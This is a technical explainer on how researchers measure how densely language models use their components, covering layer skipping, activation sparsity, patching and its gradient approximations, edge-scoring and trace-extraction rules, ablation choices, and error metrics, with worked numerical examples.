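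In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found that layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models contribute much less to the residual stream than those in the first half. Skipping a layer in the second half also has a much smaller effect on later computation and on the output. They conclude that deeper models use their extra layers for finer adjustments rather than new kinds of computation. Whether such adjustments count as necessary depends on the error measure.

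The effects of skipping single layers also can't be added up to predict the effect of skipping several. If layers 20 and 21 do overlapping work, a model may perform almost as well without one of them but much worse without both.

### Why sparsity for one token does not permit permanent pruning

If a token needs only 5% of the neurons, it may seem wasteful to store the other 95%. The trouble is that other tokens need different ones. Suppose that each token used a random 5% of the neurons, independently of all other tokens. The share that at least one of $n$ tokens used would be

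$$1 - 0.95^{\,n},$$

which is 40% after 10 tokens and 99.4% after 100. A model could then be 95% sparse for every token and have almost no neurons to spare.

Real neurons differ widely in how often they fire. Li and colleagues recorded neuron activity in the first MLP block of T5-Base over 409,600 tokens. A few neurons were active on about half of the tokens, but 93.5% were active on fewer than one in ten. Because of these differences, the set of neurons used by at least one token grows more slowly as tokens are added. If half the neurons fired on 9% of tokens and half on 1%, the average would still be 5%, but 100 tokens would use only about 82% of the neurons.

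Every neuron in the T5 block fired at least once, and the least active fired on about four of the 409,600 tokens. 99% of the neurons fired on more than 1% of tokens. If a neuron has a 1% chance of firing on each token, independently of the others, it has a 99.3% chance of firing at least once in 500 tokens.

Some models have dead neurons. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) found that more than 70% of the neurons in some early layers of the 66-billion-parameter OPT model never fired on a large, varied collection of text. Developers could permanently delete these neurons, though some might fire on text outside the sample. Liu and colleagues also tested OPT models, so part of the 95% they reported may come from neurons that fire on almost no input.

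Tokens in the same text also tend to use similar neurons. Cetin and colleagues report that nonzero activations are highly correlated within a sequence. Liu and colleagues counted the heads and neurons that at least one input in a batch used, and found that this number grew more slowly than the batch. They took this to mean that some parts are used far more than others. But the number would grow more slowly than the batch even if all parts were used equally often, because inputs would share some of them by chance. If each input used an independent random 5% of the neurons, 32 inputs would together use about 81% of them. Evidence of more overlap than chance would produce has to come from comparing the count with the curve for independent use, not with a straight line.

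Xu and colleagues looked instead for entries that stay active on every token. Their share falls roughly exponentially as the text gets longer, and even when the threshold removes only 10% of the entries per token, always-active entries become hard to find. So the model does not use one large fixed set of entries for all tokens and leave the rest inactive.

Permanent pruning removes less of a model than can be skipped for each token. Liu and colleagues cite a figure of 60% for SparseGPT, which permanently removes individual weights, compared with the 85% they could skip for a given input. The comparison is rough because they skipped whole heads and neurons, which are harder to remove than individual weights.

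Permanent pruning doesn't measure how many weights a task requires, either. In *The Propensity for Density in Feed-Forward Models*, Schoots, Jackson and colleagues trained small image classifiers of different widths, then removed the smallest weights step by step, without retraining, until accuracy fell by 5%. A standard network for recognising handwritten digits had 266,200 weights and needed 43% of them, or about 115,000. A network five times as wide had 1,931,000 and needed 32%, or about 622,000, which is more than twice the standard network's total. These networks are tiny and aren't language models, but they show that a model can need many more weights than its task requires.

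### Accuracy as a test of disuse

If removing part of a model doesn't lower its accuracy, this shows only that the model can reach the same score without that part, perhaps because another part supplies the same information. It doesn't show that the intact model wasn't using the part, though researchers often conclude this.

Accuracy can stay the same even when a model's answers change. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the reduced model gets eight of those wrong but eight others right, both score 60%. The results for OPT-66B suggest that answers do change in this way. When Liu and colleagues skipped half of the model, its accuracy rose from 39.3% to 42.9% on one test of textual inference and fell from 60.3% to 58.8% on another. They reasonably describe this as no loss of accuracy, but both scores would have stayed exactly the same if the skipped parts had no effect.

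Multiple-choice tests are especially likely to miss changes in a model's output because they compare only the probabilities of the listed answers. For example, the full model might give answer A a probability of 0.50 and answer B 0.20, while the reduced model gives them 0.12 and 0.10. Both models choose A, but 0.48 of the probability has moved to other tokens. The total variation distance, which measures how far two distributions differ on a scale from 0 to 1, is therefore at least 0.48.

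Perplexity is a stricter test. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the tokens that actually come next in a text, so lower is better. OPT-175B does well on it. When Liu and colleagues skipped 85% of the MLP neurons, perplexity went from 10.82 to 10.80 on one collection of text and from 7.72 to 7.74 on another. Models with smooth activation functions do worse. With TEAL, Xu and colleagues measured the following for Llama3-8B.

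| Share of entries set to zero | Perplexity | Average probability of the actual next token, compared with the full model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.75 | 100% |
| 25% | 6.88 | 98% |
| 50% | 8.34 | 81% |
| 60% | 11.62 | 58% |

The last column is calculated from the perplexities. Going from 50% to 60% does much more harm than going from 0% to 25%, so how sparse the model appears depends heavily on how much loss the researcher accepts. Even perplexity depends only on the probability given to the token that actually came next, so a reduced model could redistribute probability among the other tokens without changing its perplexity.

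Part of the damage from thresholding comes from removing many small contributions that add up. Xu and colleagues added a fixed vector to each layer and trained these vectors to make the sparse model's output resemble the full model's. At 50% zeros, this lowered the perplexity of Llama3-8B from 8.34 to 7.83, undoing about a third of the increase. Because the vectors are the same for every input, they can't replace information about a particular input, but they can restore the constant part of what the removed entries contributed together.

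Long answers can reveal changes that short tests miss, because every token a model writes becomes part of its next input. Szatkowski and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-4B that writes out its reasoning before it answers. As they removed more activations, its accuracy on a general-knowledge benchmark fell more steeply than the ordinary version's, because it wrote longer answers that often reached the length limit. A test that only compares the probabilities of four given answers would not have detected this.

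## Ranking the connections and extracting a subgraph

Researchers can rank neurons by activation size, because each activation is a single number. An edge in the token-wise graph carries a vector, so researchers must give it an importance score before they can rank it. Patching produces this score by changing the edge and rerunning the model. Researchers can also use gradients to estimate the outcome of patching. Single-pass attribution computes a score from the vectors in one ordinary run. Researchers then need a search rule to assemble high-scoring edges into a connected subgraph.

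### Patching

Patching compares two inputs. For the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary", a suitable contrast has "Peter" as the giver. The researcher runs the model on both sentences and records the internal values. They then rerun the original sentence with one edge carrying its value from the contrasting run. Let $M$ be a number read from the output, such as the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". If the edge's value is $a$ in the original run and $a+\delta$ in the contrasting one, its importance is

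$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a).$$

A large drop in $M$ means that the model's preference for "Mary" depended on the value the edge carried. Mueller and colleagues note that this substitution has an advantage over using a constant or adding noise, because the model would actually produce the substituted value on some input.

The drawback is that patching requires one forward pass per edge. Even GPT-2 small has on the order of 10,000 edges when the graph merges token positions, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026). At one second per pass, patching all 5,022,103 edges in the earlier 100-token example would take 58 days for a single prediction.

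Ferrando and Voita compared the running time of their single-pass method, Information Flow Routes, with that of ACDC, which uses patching to search for circuits automatically. On 50 sentences like the one about Mary and John, ACDC takes 8 minutes on one GPU and Information Flow Routes takes 5 seconds. They took the ACDC figure from its developers' report, so the hundredfold difference is approximate.

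### Estimating the effect of patching from gradients

A gradient gives the rate at which the output changes as an internal value changes. One backward pass, the same procedure that training uses, computes the gradients for all edges at once. Attribution patching multiplies each edge's gradient by the difference between the two runs:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta .$$

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains. The estimate is exact if the output responds to the change in a straight line. When the response curves, the leading part of the error is

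$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta ,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Suppose that $M(a) = 4a - a^2$, and that patching changes $a$ from 0 to 3. The true effect is $12 - 9 = 3$. The gradient at 0 is 4, so attribution patching gives 12, four times too much. The second derivative is −2, which makes the correction $\tfrac{1}{2}\times(-2)\times 9 = -9$ and recovers the right answer.

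*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that most of this error comes from the rest of the network rather than from the patched component. The curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based on the component's own curvature made the estimates worse. Calculating the correction for the whole network takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass, and applying it in five smaller steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

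Another remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the two values, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does for edges. In the example, the gradient falls steadily from 4 to −2, so its average is 1 and the estimate is again 3. Averaging takes a lot of compute in large models. Zhang and Wang estimate that one such method takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more.

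Even exact patching scores can mislead when researchers use them to remove many edges at once. As with layers, if two edges do overlapping work, removing either one alone may have little effect even when removing both matters. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) therefore estimates the effect of changing several edges simultaneously. The 5 million edges in the token-wise graph form more than 12 trillion pairs, too many to measure separately.

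### Ordinary text has no natural contrast

Patching measures only what differs between the two inputs. An edge that carries the same vector in both runs has $\delta = 0$, so it scores zero even if the model couldn't make either prediction without it. This helps isolate one task, but it makes patching poorly suited to estimating the density of a whole prediction.

The choice of contrast therefore largely defines the task, as Mueller and colleagues point out. Replacing a name in the Mary and John sentence with a random one would change the task to choosing the right name over a random name. Ferrando and Voita give another example, in which GPT-2 small must supply a later end year for a war that began in 1741. Earlier research had used a contrast in which the first year ended in 01. When Ferrando and Voita scored the heads on both inputs, every head that was important for the original was also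 important for the contrast. They had expected this, because a war that began in 1701 must still end in a later year. When the year in the contrast ended in 00, the heads responsible for the comparison became less important.

For ordinary text, it is unclear what the contrast should be. The next word after "The river rises in the hills north of" could depend on the grammar, the river or the direction, and changing each one would test for something different. The two inputs also have to align token by token. In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) could contrast "walk" with "walked" in English, but they had no comparable pair in Chinese, where verbs have the same form in both tenses. They used Information Flow Routes instead, which needs no contrast, though they observe that it tends to find larger circuits with more general-purpose components.

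In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec and colleagues give two reasons for not using patching. There is no universal contrasting input for general text, and patching millions of edges in a model with 14 billion parameters is intractable. The second reason doesn't apply to gradient approximations of patching. Syed and colleagues introduced the gradient approximation for edges in the same paper that Kervadec and colleagues cite as an example of patching.

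### Information Flow Routes

Ferrando and Voita score each edge by how close its vector is to the sum it helps to form. If the vectors $z_1, \dots, z_m$ enter a node and add up to $y$, then

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\; 0\big),$$

$$\text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k, y)} .$$

The L1 norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose $(5,1)$, $(3,3)$ and $(-2,0)$ enter a node, where they add up to $(6,4)$. The norm of this sum is 10. The first two vectors are each at a distance of 4 from the sum, so their proximities are both $10 - 4 = 6$. The third is at a distance of 12, which is more than 10, so its proximity is zero. Normalising the proximities gives importances of 50%, 50% and 0%.

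The search begins at the final token's vector after the last layer and works backwards. It keeps every incoming edge whose importance exceeds a threshold $\tau$, moves to the nodes where those edges start, and repeats the test there. It stops when no new nodes remain. For GPT-2 small, Ferrando and Voita used thresholds of 0.03 and 0.04, so an edge was kept only if it supplied more than 3% or 4% of the node it entered.

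On the Mary and John task, the resulting subgraphs consisted largely of heads that earlier patching experiments had identified. They also included several heads that were present for nearly every sentence but absent from the patching circuit. These extra heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for contrasting sentences, as expected if the heads perform general functions that both sentences require.

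The importance scores are local, so a score of 50% means that an edge supplies half of one node, not half of the prediction. The search doesn't multiply scores along a path, so an edge that supplies 90% of a node four steps below the output node can rank above an edge that supplies 40% of the output node, even if each step in between carries only half. Multiplying the scores along the path would give the lower edge a share of less than 6% of the output node.

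### Two ways of scoring by size

Kervadec and colleagues keep the backward search but replace proximity with the size of the vector. In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec and colleagues report that the original similarity score corresponded poorly to how well a subgraph reproduced the output distribution. They define the importance of an edge $e$ with vector $\mathbf{v}_e$ as

$$I(e) = \lVert \mathbf{v}_e \rVert_1$$

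and keep each edge that is connected to the trace and has a score of at least $\tau$. Lowering the threshold in 15 steps gives traces of increasing size.

In the later study, Kervadec and colleagues divide the size of each vector by the total size of all vectors entering the same node:

$$I(e) = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{v}_e \rVert_1}{\sum_{e' \to v} \lVert \mathbf{v}_{e'} \rVert_1}.$$

They also replace the threshold with a best-first search for a trace with a fixed number of edges. The algorithm keeps a list of available edges, starting with those that enter the output node. At each step, it moves the highest-scoring edge from the list to the trace. If it hasn't visited that edge's source node before, it adds the edges entering that node to the list. It stops when the trace has the required number of edges. The trace sizes range from 0.001% to 80% of the graph.

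The table gives a small example of how the methods differ. The residual and MLP edges entering each node start at the node below it. The heads bring information from other tokens, but the example omits those tokens' own inputs.

| Node | Incoming edge | Size | Share of the node's total | Raw size, threshold of 10 | Normalised size, four edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Residual | 80 | 80% | Kept | Added first |
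| Output | MLP | 20 | 20% | Kept | |
| Second | Residual | 70 | 87.5% | Kept | Added second |
| Second | Head | 6 | 7.5% | | |
| Second | Head | 4 | 5% | | |
| Third | Residual | 8 | 40% | | |
| Third | MLP | 12 | 60% | Kept | Added third |
| Lowest | Residual | 5 | 62.5% | | Added fourth |
| Lowest | Head | 3 | 37.5% | | |

Both traces have four edges. The raw threshold keeps 80, 20, 70 and 12 but drops both edges into the lowest node because they are below 10, which cuts the path to the input. When the researcher reruns the model with only the four remaining edges, the lowest node receives nothing, so those edges can't pass on any information about the text. The normalised search keeps 80, 70, 12 and 5, which form an unbroken path from the input to the output.

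The sizes are simplified for easy arithmetic. In a real model, a residual edge carries the whole vector of its source node, and the L1 norm of a sum can't exceed the sum of the norms. The norms of the vectors entering the third node would therefore have to total at least 70. Changing the 12 to 62 would satisfy this condition, and both methods would still select the same edges.

Very small traces may not reach the input, whatever scoring rule is used. A path uses at least two edges per layer, one through or around the attention block and one through or around the MLP block, so a path through a 32-layer model needs at least 64. For the 50-token graph described earlier, the three smallest budgets in the later study would allow only 12, 25 and 50 edges. Large errors at those sizes would result from the model's depth and wouldn't be evidence of how it processes a particular sentence.

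### The search rule makes little difference

The two traces in the example differ because of the scores, not the search method. A best-first search on the raw sizes adds the edges of size 80, 70, 20 and 12, the same edges that the threshold of 10 keeps. A threshold of 60% on the normalised scores keeps the same four edges as the best-first search on those scores.

In any such graph, every threshold trace is an initial segment of the best-first order. Let $T$ be the trace for a threshold $\tau$, and suppose that a best-first search with the same scores has so far added some edges of $T$, but not all, and no others. For any missing edge of $T$, there is a path of edges in $T$ from the output node to it. The first missing edge on this path is available to the search, since the edges before it have already been added, and its score is at least $\tau$. The search picks the highest-scoring available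 edge, so the edge it picks also scores at least $\tau$. That edge enters a node that $T$ has reached, so it is also in $T$. By induction, the search adds all of $T$ before any other edge.

The best-first search can also produce traces of sizes that a threshold can't. In the example, no threshold on the normalised scores gives a trace of one edge, because any threshold low enough to include the first edge, at 80%, also includes the edge behind it, at 87.5%. A fixed budget avoids such jumps and gives every input a trace of the same relative size, which makes errors easier to compare.

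The two studies may not have used different scores, either. The formula printed in *Sparse or Dense?* uses the raw norm, but the paper's thresholds run from $10^{-7}$ to 1. A vector of 4,096 numbers has an L1 norm below 1 only if its entries average less than 0.00025 in absolute value, so these thresholds would be surprisingly low for raw norms. They would be natural for shares, which can't exceed 1. Information Flow Routes, the method that Kervadec and colleagues adapted, uses shares.

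The reported trace sizes are also consistent with normalised scores. At a threshold of 0.1%, traces for OLMo2-7B contain 30% of the edges on average. In a model with 32 heads, the 25th token receives 801 edges at each attention block, so each edge's average share of the total score is about 0.12%, and a threshold of 0.1% could plausibly keep about 30% of them. Kervadec and colleagues probably normalised the scores, but their description is unclear on this, and *Sparse or Dense?* states only that its code will be released. If they did normalise, both studies selected edges in essentially the same order.

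### How the scoring rules compare

In the later study, Kervadec and colleagues compared several scores by the error of the traces they produced at the same size.

| Score | How it ranks an edge | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | Size of its vector as a share of all sizes entering the node | Ignores direction |
| L2 norm | The same, with the square root of the sum of squares as the size | A few large entries can dominate |
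| Target-normalised norm | Size relative to the node's final vector | Scores rise when contributions cancel |
| Proximity | Closeness to the node's final vector | Depends on how the researcher treats negative values |
| Cosine similarity | Angle between the edge's vector and the node's | Ignores size |

Scores based on size generally did better than those based on alignment, and the L1 norm did as well as the L2 norm or better. A random search that added residual and MLP edges first did worse than the L1 score at every trace size, so size is an informative guide to importance.

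The result for proximity is less conclusive, because Kervadec and colleagues changed the formula. They add the absolute value of the node's lowest score to every edge, whereas the original formula sets negative values to zero. Consider a node with 3,201 incoming edges, of which two have a value of 6, one has −2 and the rest have 0. The original formula gives each of the two leading edges a share of 50%. The changed formula raises their values to 8, but it also raises 3,198 irrelevant edges to 2, so each leading edge's share falls to about 0.12%. An MLP node has only two incoming edges, so a best-first search would strongly favour them over attention edges. This may account for part of proximity's poor result, although the similarity score in the earlier study also did badly.

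None of these scores uses gradients, although they could have been feasible to compute. Kervadec and colleagues report the following times for a 13-billion-parameter model and 40-word inputs on an NVIDIA A30 GPU, with the search running on a CPU.

| Step | Time for 100 inputs | Average per input |
|---|---|---|
| Score all edges in one forward pass | 2 hours 10 minutes | 78 seconds |
| Extract traces of 26 sizes | 50 minutes | 30 seconds |
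| Run the model with each trace | 32 hours | 19 minutes |

For all 5,000 inputs, the three steps would take about 73 days, with more than 90% of that time spent testing the traces. If a backward pass tripled the scoring time, the total would increase by only about 12%, although gradients would also require more memory.

### Whether large vectors matter most

Measuring contributions by size predates both studies. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed it as an improvement on attention weights, which leave out the size of the vector a head copies. A head that gives one token a weight of 0.9 and copies a vector of size 1 from it adds a vector of size 0.9. If the head gives another token a weight of 0.1 but copies a vector of size 20 from it, it adds a vector of size 2.

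Another reason to measure size relative to the rest of the node is that this approximately accounts for normalisation, which raw size does not. Before a block reads the residual stream, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size. *Observable Propagation* (2023) shows that the gradient through this step is roughly inversely proportional to the size of its input. Adding a vector of size 10 to a stream of size 100 therefore has about the same effect as adding one of size 1 to a stream of size 10.

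Shares can still be misleading when a few entries are very large. For example, a residual vector of 4,096 numbers with an average absolute value of 0.1 has a total absolute value of about 410. If one entry grows to 1,000, the total rises to about 1,410. Other contributions with a combined size of 100 would then fall from 20% of the node to 7%, even if later blocks barely use the large entry. The L2 norm would be even more sensitive, because the large entry would account for almost all of the sum of squares.

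Contributions can also cancel. Suppose a node receives $(10,0)$ from the residual edge, $(0,50)$ from one head and $(0,-49)$ from another. They add up to $(10,1)$, so the heads together contribute almost nothing. But measured by size, each head's share is about 45% and the residual edge's is only 9%. A small subgraph might include only one of the heads, leaving a large error that the other head cancels in the full model. The original proximity score handles this case much better, giving the residual edge 100% and both heads zero.

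A small vector can matter more than a large one because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If two tokens have equal scores and all others have negligible probability, each has a probability of about 50%. A vector that adds 50 to both scores leaves the two probabilities essentially unchanged, while one that adds 2 to only the first score raises that token's probability to about 88%. The effect depends on the vector's direction relative to the matrix that produces the scores, which the L1 norm doesn't measure. Small vectors can also have large effects earlier in the model, for instance by changing which token a later head attends to.

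A gradient score could detect these differences without a contrasting input. If the replacement value is zero, then $\delta = -\mathbf{v}_e$, and the estimated effect of removing the edge is $-\nabla M \cdot \mathbf{v}_e$. The researcher would have to choose an output measure $M$, such as the log probability of the most likely token. The total variation distance from the full model wouldn't work, because it is zero when nothing is missing and has no well-defined gradient there. The estimate would also be least reliable for large changes, such as removing most of a graph.

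Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge that the size of an edge's vector doesn't guarantee its causal importance, and describe their trace sizes as an upper bound on the size of the smallest faithful subgraph. If a trace with 1% of the edges reproduces a prediction to within some error, then 1% is enough, and a better ranking could only lower the figure. A trace that fails to reproduce the prediction is harder to interpret. *Sparse or Dense?* reports that the edges with the largest vectors often couldn't reproduce the output, which could mean that the computation is dense or that the ranking missed a smaller set of edges that would have been enough.

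## Removing the rest and measuring the damage

A ranking only produces candidate traces. To test whether one of them reproduces the prediction, the researcher reruns the model with everything outside the trace ablated and compares the new output with the original. Later layers still add up whatever reaches them, so the researcher must choose a replacement for each missing contribution, and that choice alone can change the measured damage severalfold.

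### What to put in place of a removed part

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the usual replacements, namely zero, the component's average over a set of inputs (mean ablation) and its value on another input drawn at random (resample ablation). Li and Janson add a method of their own, optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage on average:

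$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x,a),\, M(x)\big).$$

Here $M(x)$ is the full model's output for input $x$, $M_A(x,a)$ is the output when component $A$ is fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two. They find the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

All four replacements are independent of the current input, so they all delete the same information. The damage differs because a replacement can also mislead the later layers, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The replacement can make the model treat the input as a different one, or produce a combination of values that never occurred in training. Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond that caused by the optimal constant to spoofing.

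Suppose, for example, that a component outputs 9 on half of all inputs and 11 on the other half, and that the damage is the square of the change in this number. Zero ablation causes an average damage of $(81+121)/2 = 101$. Mean ablation replaces every value with 10, for a damage of 1. Random resampling leaves the value unchanged half the time and changes it by 2 otherwise, for an average damage of $(0+4)/2 = 2$. The only information in the output is whether it is 9 or 11, but zero ablation makes the component look about 100 times as important as mean ablation does.

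Mean ablation can also give misleading results. If a component outputs −1 and 1 equally often and later layers use only the square of that output, its mean is 0, a value it never takes. Zero and mean ablation therefore both change the square from 1 to 0. The optimal constant is either 1 or −1, which does no damage because the square stays at 1.

Li and Janson measured these differences in GPT-2 small as it completed sentences like the one about Mary and John. For the median attention head or MLP block, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. The best 1,000-edge circuit under optimal ablation had 62% less error than the best under mean ablation and 88% less than the best under resampling.

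Spoofing makes computation look denser than it is, because the researcher has to keep parts that carry no needed information when removing them would disrupt the model. Each method can also make computation look sparser than it is.

| Replacement | How it can inflate density | How it can deflate density |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Removes the constant part of a contribution, which later layers may depend on | Normalisation enlarges what remains and can hide part of the loss |
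| Mean | May be a value that the component never outputs | Supplies whatever the sampled inputs have in common |
| Resampled value | Brings in misleading information from another input | Also supplies what the inputs have in common |
| Optimal constant | May still mislead later layers to some extent | Training may let the constants do part of the task |

Mean ablation and resampling leave some information in place, which matters most on narrow tasks. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explain that these methods remove only the information that varies across the inputs. If every sentence follows the same template, the average activations already indicate that a name comes next, so a circuit doesn't have to compute this. As with patching, this helps isolate one task but is a drawback when estimating how dense the computation behind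 a whole prediction is.

A circuit that passes one of these tests may fail a stricter one, such as causal scrubbing. In early experiments with their weight-sparse models, Gao and colleagues found that even one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

### Zero ablation in whole predictions

Both studies by Kervadec and colleagues use zero ablation, so part of the error they measure is probably disruption rather than lost information. That would make the models look denser than they are. Xu and colleagues partly repaired the damage from zeroing by using fixed vectors, which work much like optimal constants, and this also suggests that some of the error is disruption. Li and Janson's figures don't show how much, because they come from single components and small circuits in one small model. Replacing edges with their means would be a useful next test,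 but Kervadec and colleagues leave it to future work because it is technically difficult in such a fine-grained graph.

*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* also tries a milder way of removing attention edges. A head computes a score for each source position, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the trace leaves out the third edge. Removing the edge after the softmax leaves the other weights at 0.5 and 0.3, so the head's output shrinks. Removing it before the softmax raises them to 0.625 and 0.375, which still add up to 1.

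Kervadec and colleagues report that removing edges before the softmax gave results consistent with their main ones, though they give no figures. This is some evidence that the shrinking of head outputs doesn't explain their findings. It doesn't show what would happen if they replaced MLP contributions with something other than zero. Removing edges before the softmax can also distort a head, because a head that keeps only one edge, with an original weight of 0.2, would copy that token's information at five times the original strength.

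### Measuring the error

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens. The full model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the trace gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The simplest measure, top-token match, records no error, since both give the first token the highest probability.

The total variation distance counts how much probability has moved:

$$\delta_{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_v |P(v)-Q(v)| = \tfrac12(0.2+0.1+0.1) = 0.2 .$$

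It also means that if a program sampled one token from each distribution, and coordinated the two draws so that the tokens agreed as often as possible, they would still differ 20% of the time.

Many circuit studies use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which compares probabilities by their ratio:

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)} .$$

In the example, the KL divergence is about 0.09. KL divergence has no upper limit, and a single unlikely token can dominate it. If the full model gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the trace gives it one in ten billion, that token alone adds about 0.18 to the KL divergence, twice the total in the example, but at most 0.01 to the total variation distance. Kervadec and colleagues chose total variation for this reason, and because a measure between 0 and 1 keeps their summary score stable. Total variation is less sensitive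 to rare tokens, which can matter when a model writes long texts.

Kervadec and colleagues also use a measure they call nucleus reconstruction. The nucleus for a given percentage is the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least that percentage. They ask how large a trace must be to recover the full model's nucleus at 1%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 90%.

Recovering the top 1% of the probability mass means only getting the most likely token right, unless that token has a probability below 1%. In the example, the first token has a probability of 0.5, so it makes up the whole nucleus at 1%, and also at 10% or 50%. Even when the token is right, its probability may be far off.

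The measure can also switch between success and failure as the threshold rises. If a match requires the same set of tokens, the trace in the example succeeds at 50%, where both nuclei contain only the first token. It fails at 60%, where the full model's nucleus contains two tokens and the trace's contains one, and succeeds again at 75%, where both contain two. In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec and colleagues describe nucleus reconstruction as easier to interpret than total variation but less stable.

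| Measure | Result in the example | What it can miss or exaggerate |
|---|---|---|
| Top-token match | No error | Misses every change that leaves the same token in first place |
| KL divergence | 0.09 | Exaggerates errors on very unlikely tokens |
| Total variation distance | 0.2 | Gives little weight to rare tokens |
| Nucleus reconstruction | Correct at 50%, wrong at 60%, correct at 75% | Jumps when a small change alters the set of tokens |

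### From a curve to a density index

Testing traces of many sizes gives a curve of error against trace size for each prediction. Kervadec and colleagues summarise the curve by the area under it, which is their density index:

$$\rho = \int_0^1 \varepsilon(s)\, ds ,$$

where $\varepsilon(s)$ is the total variation distance for a trace with a share $s$ of the edges. The index is low if the error drops quickly and high if it stays large until nearly all the edges are back. Because they can test only a limited number of sizes, they estimate the area with the trapezoidal rule, which connects neighbouring points with straight lines:

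$$\hat\rho = \tfrac12 \sum_{k} (s_k - s_{k-1})\,\big[\varepsilon(s_k)+\varepsilon(s_{k-1})\big].$$

The result depends heavily on whether the horizontal axis is linear or logarithmic. The following two curves are invented for illustration.

| Trace size | Error, prediction A | Error, prediction B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Area, linear axis** | **0.13** | **0.10** |
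| **Area, logarithmic axis scaled to length 1** | **0.48** | **0.60** |

For prediction A, multiplying the width of each interval by its average error gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{linear:}\quad & 0.0099 \times 0.725 + 0.09 \times 0.35 + 0.9 \times 0.1 \approx 0.13\\
\text{logarithmic:}\quad & \big(2 \times 0.725 + 1 \times 0.35 + 1 \times 0.1\big)/4 \approx 0.48
\end{aligned}
$$

The interval from 10% to 100% of the edges takes up 90% of the linear axis and accounts for 70% of A's area. The logarithmic axis gives every power of ten the same width, so traces smaller than 1% of the graph account for about three quarters of the area. Prediction B is sparser than A on the linear axis but denser on the logarithmic one. The choice of axis can therefore change both the average and which inputs appear to need more computation.

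*Sparse or Dense?* uses the linear axis. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec and colleagues describe the index as the area under the error plotted against the logarithm of the trace size, but the formula they print is linear and starts from a trace size of zero, which has no logarithm. Until it is clear which version they computed, readers shouldn't compare index values between the two studies.

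A logarithmic index would also depend on the smallest trace tested. If the curve for A began at 0.00001 with an error of 1, its index would rise from 0.48 to about 0.58, even though the prediction had not changed.

An index of 0.5 can mean that half the model is in use or that all of it is, even on a linear axis. If the error falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as edges are added, the area under the curve is 0.5, and only the full graph reproduces the prediction exactly. The area is also 0.5 if the error stays at 1 until half the edges are present and then drops to 0, but then half the edges are enough to reproduce the prediction.

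Gaps between the tested sizes can also raise the index. Without the point at 0.1, the trapezoidal rule would connect A's errors at 0.01 and 1 with a straight line, and the linear area would nearly double to 0.25. In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec and colleagues set thresholds rather than trace sizes, so they had less control over where the gaps fell.

A researcher also can't tell from the area how many edges an accurate trace needs. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares circuits for the Mary and John task in a model with standard training and one with adversarial training. The area there is under a faithfulness curve, so higher is better, and the standard model scored 0.87 against 0.60. But its curve levelled off at 85 to 90% faithfulness, and closing the remaining gap took a much larger circuit. The adversarially trained model's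 curve was still climbing steeply in that range, so it reached 90% and 95% with a smaller circuit.

### Random traces and the test of necessity

A small error is informative only if an arbitrary trace of the same size would do worse. A purely random set of edges is an unfair comparison, because keeping only those edges would almost certainly break the model. The last token's residual path through a 32-layer model has 64 edges, and a random 1% of the graph would include all of them with probability about $10^{-128}$.

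In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec and colleagues therefore drew random traces that were connected and always included the residual edges. On 1,000 inputs to OLMo2-7B, the traces they had selected by size had lower errors than the random ones throughout. The later study's comparison with a random search, described earlier, had the same result. Neither comparison shows that the selected traces are close to the smallest possible, since even a mediocre ranking can beat a random one.

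These experiments test whether a trace is sufficient. To test whether it is necessary, Kervadec and colleagues zeroed the edges in the trace and kept the rest. They left the residual edges in place because removing them would ruin any prediction. In the earlier study, removing the selected edges did more damage than removing random ones. In the later study, removing a trace smaller than 0.01% of the graph did little harm, but the error quickly became very high as larger traces were removed.

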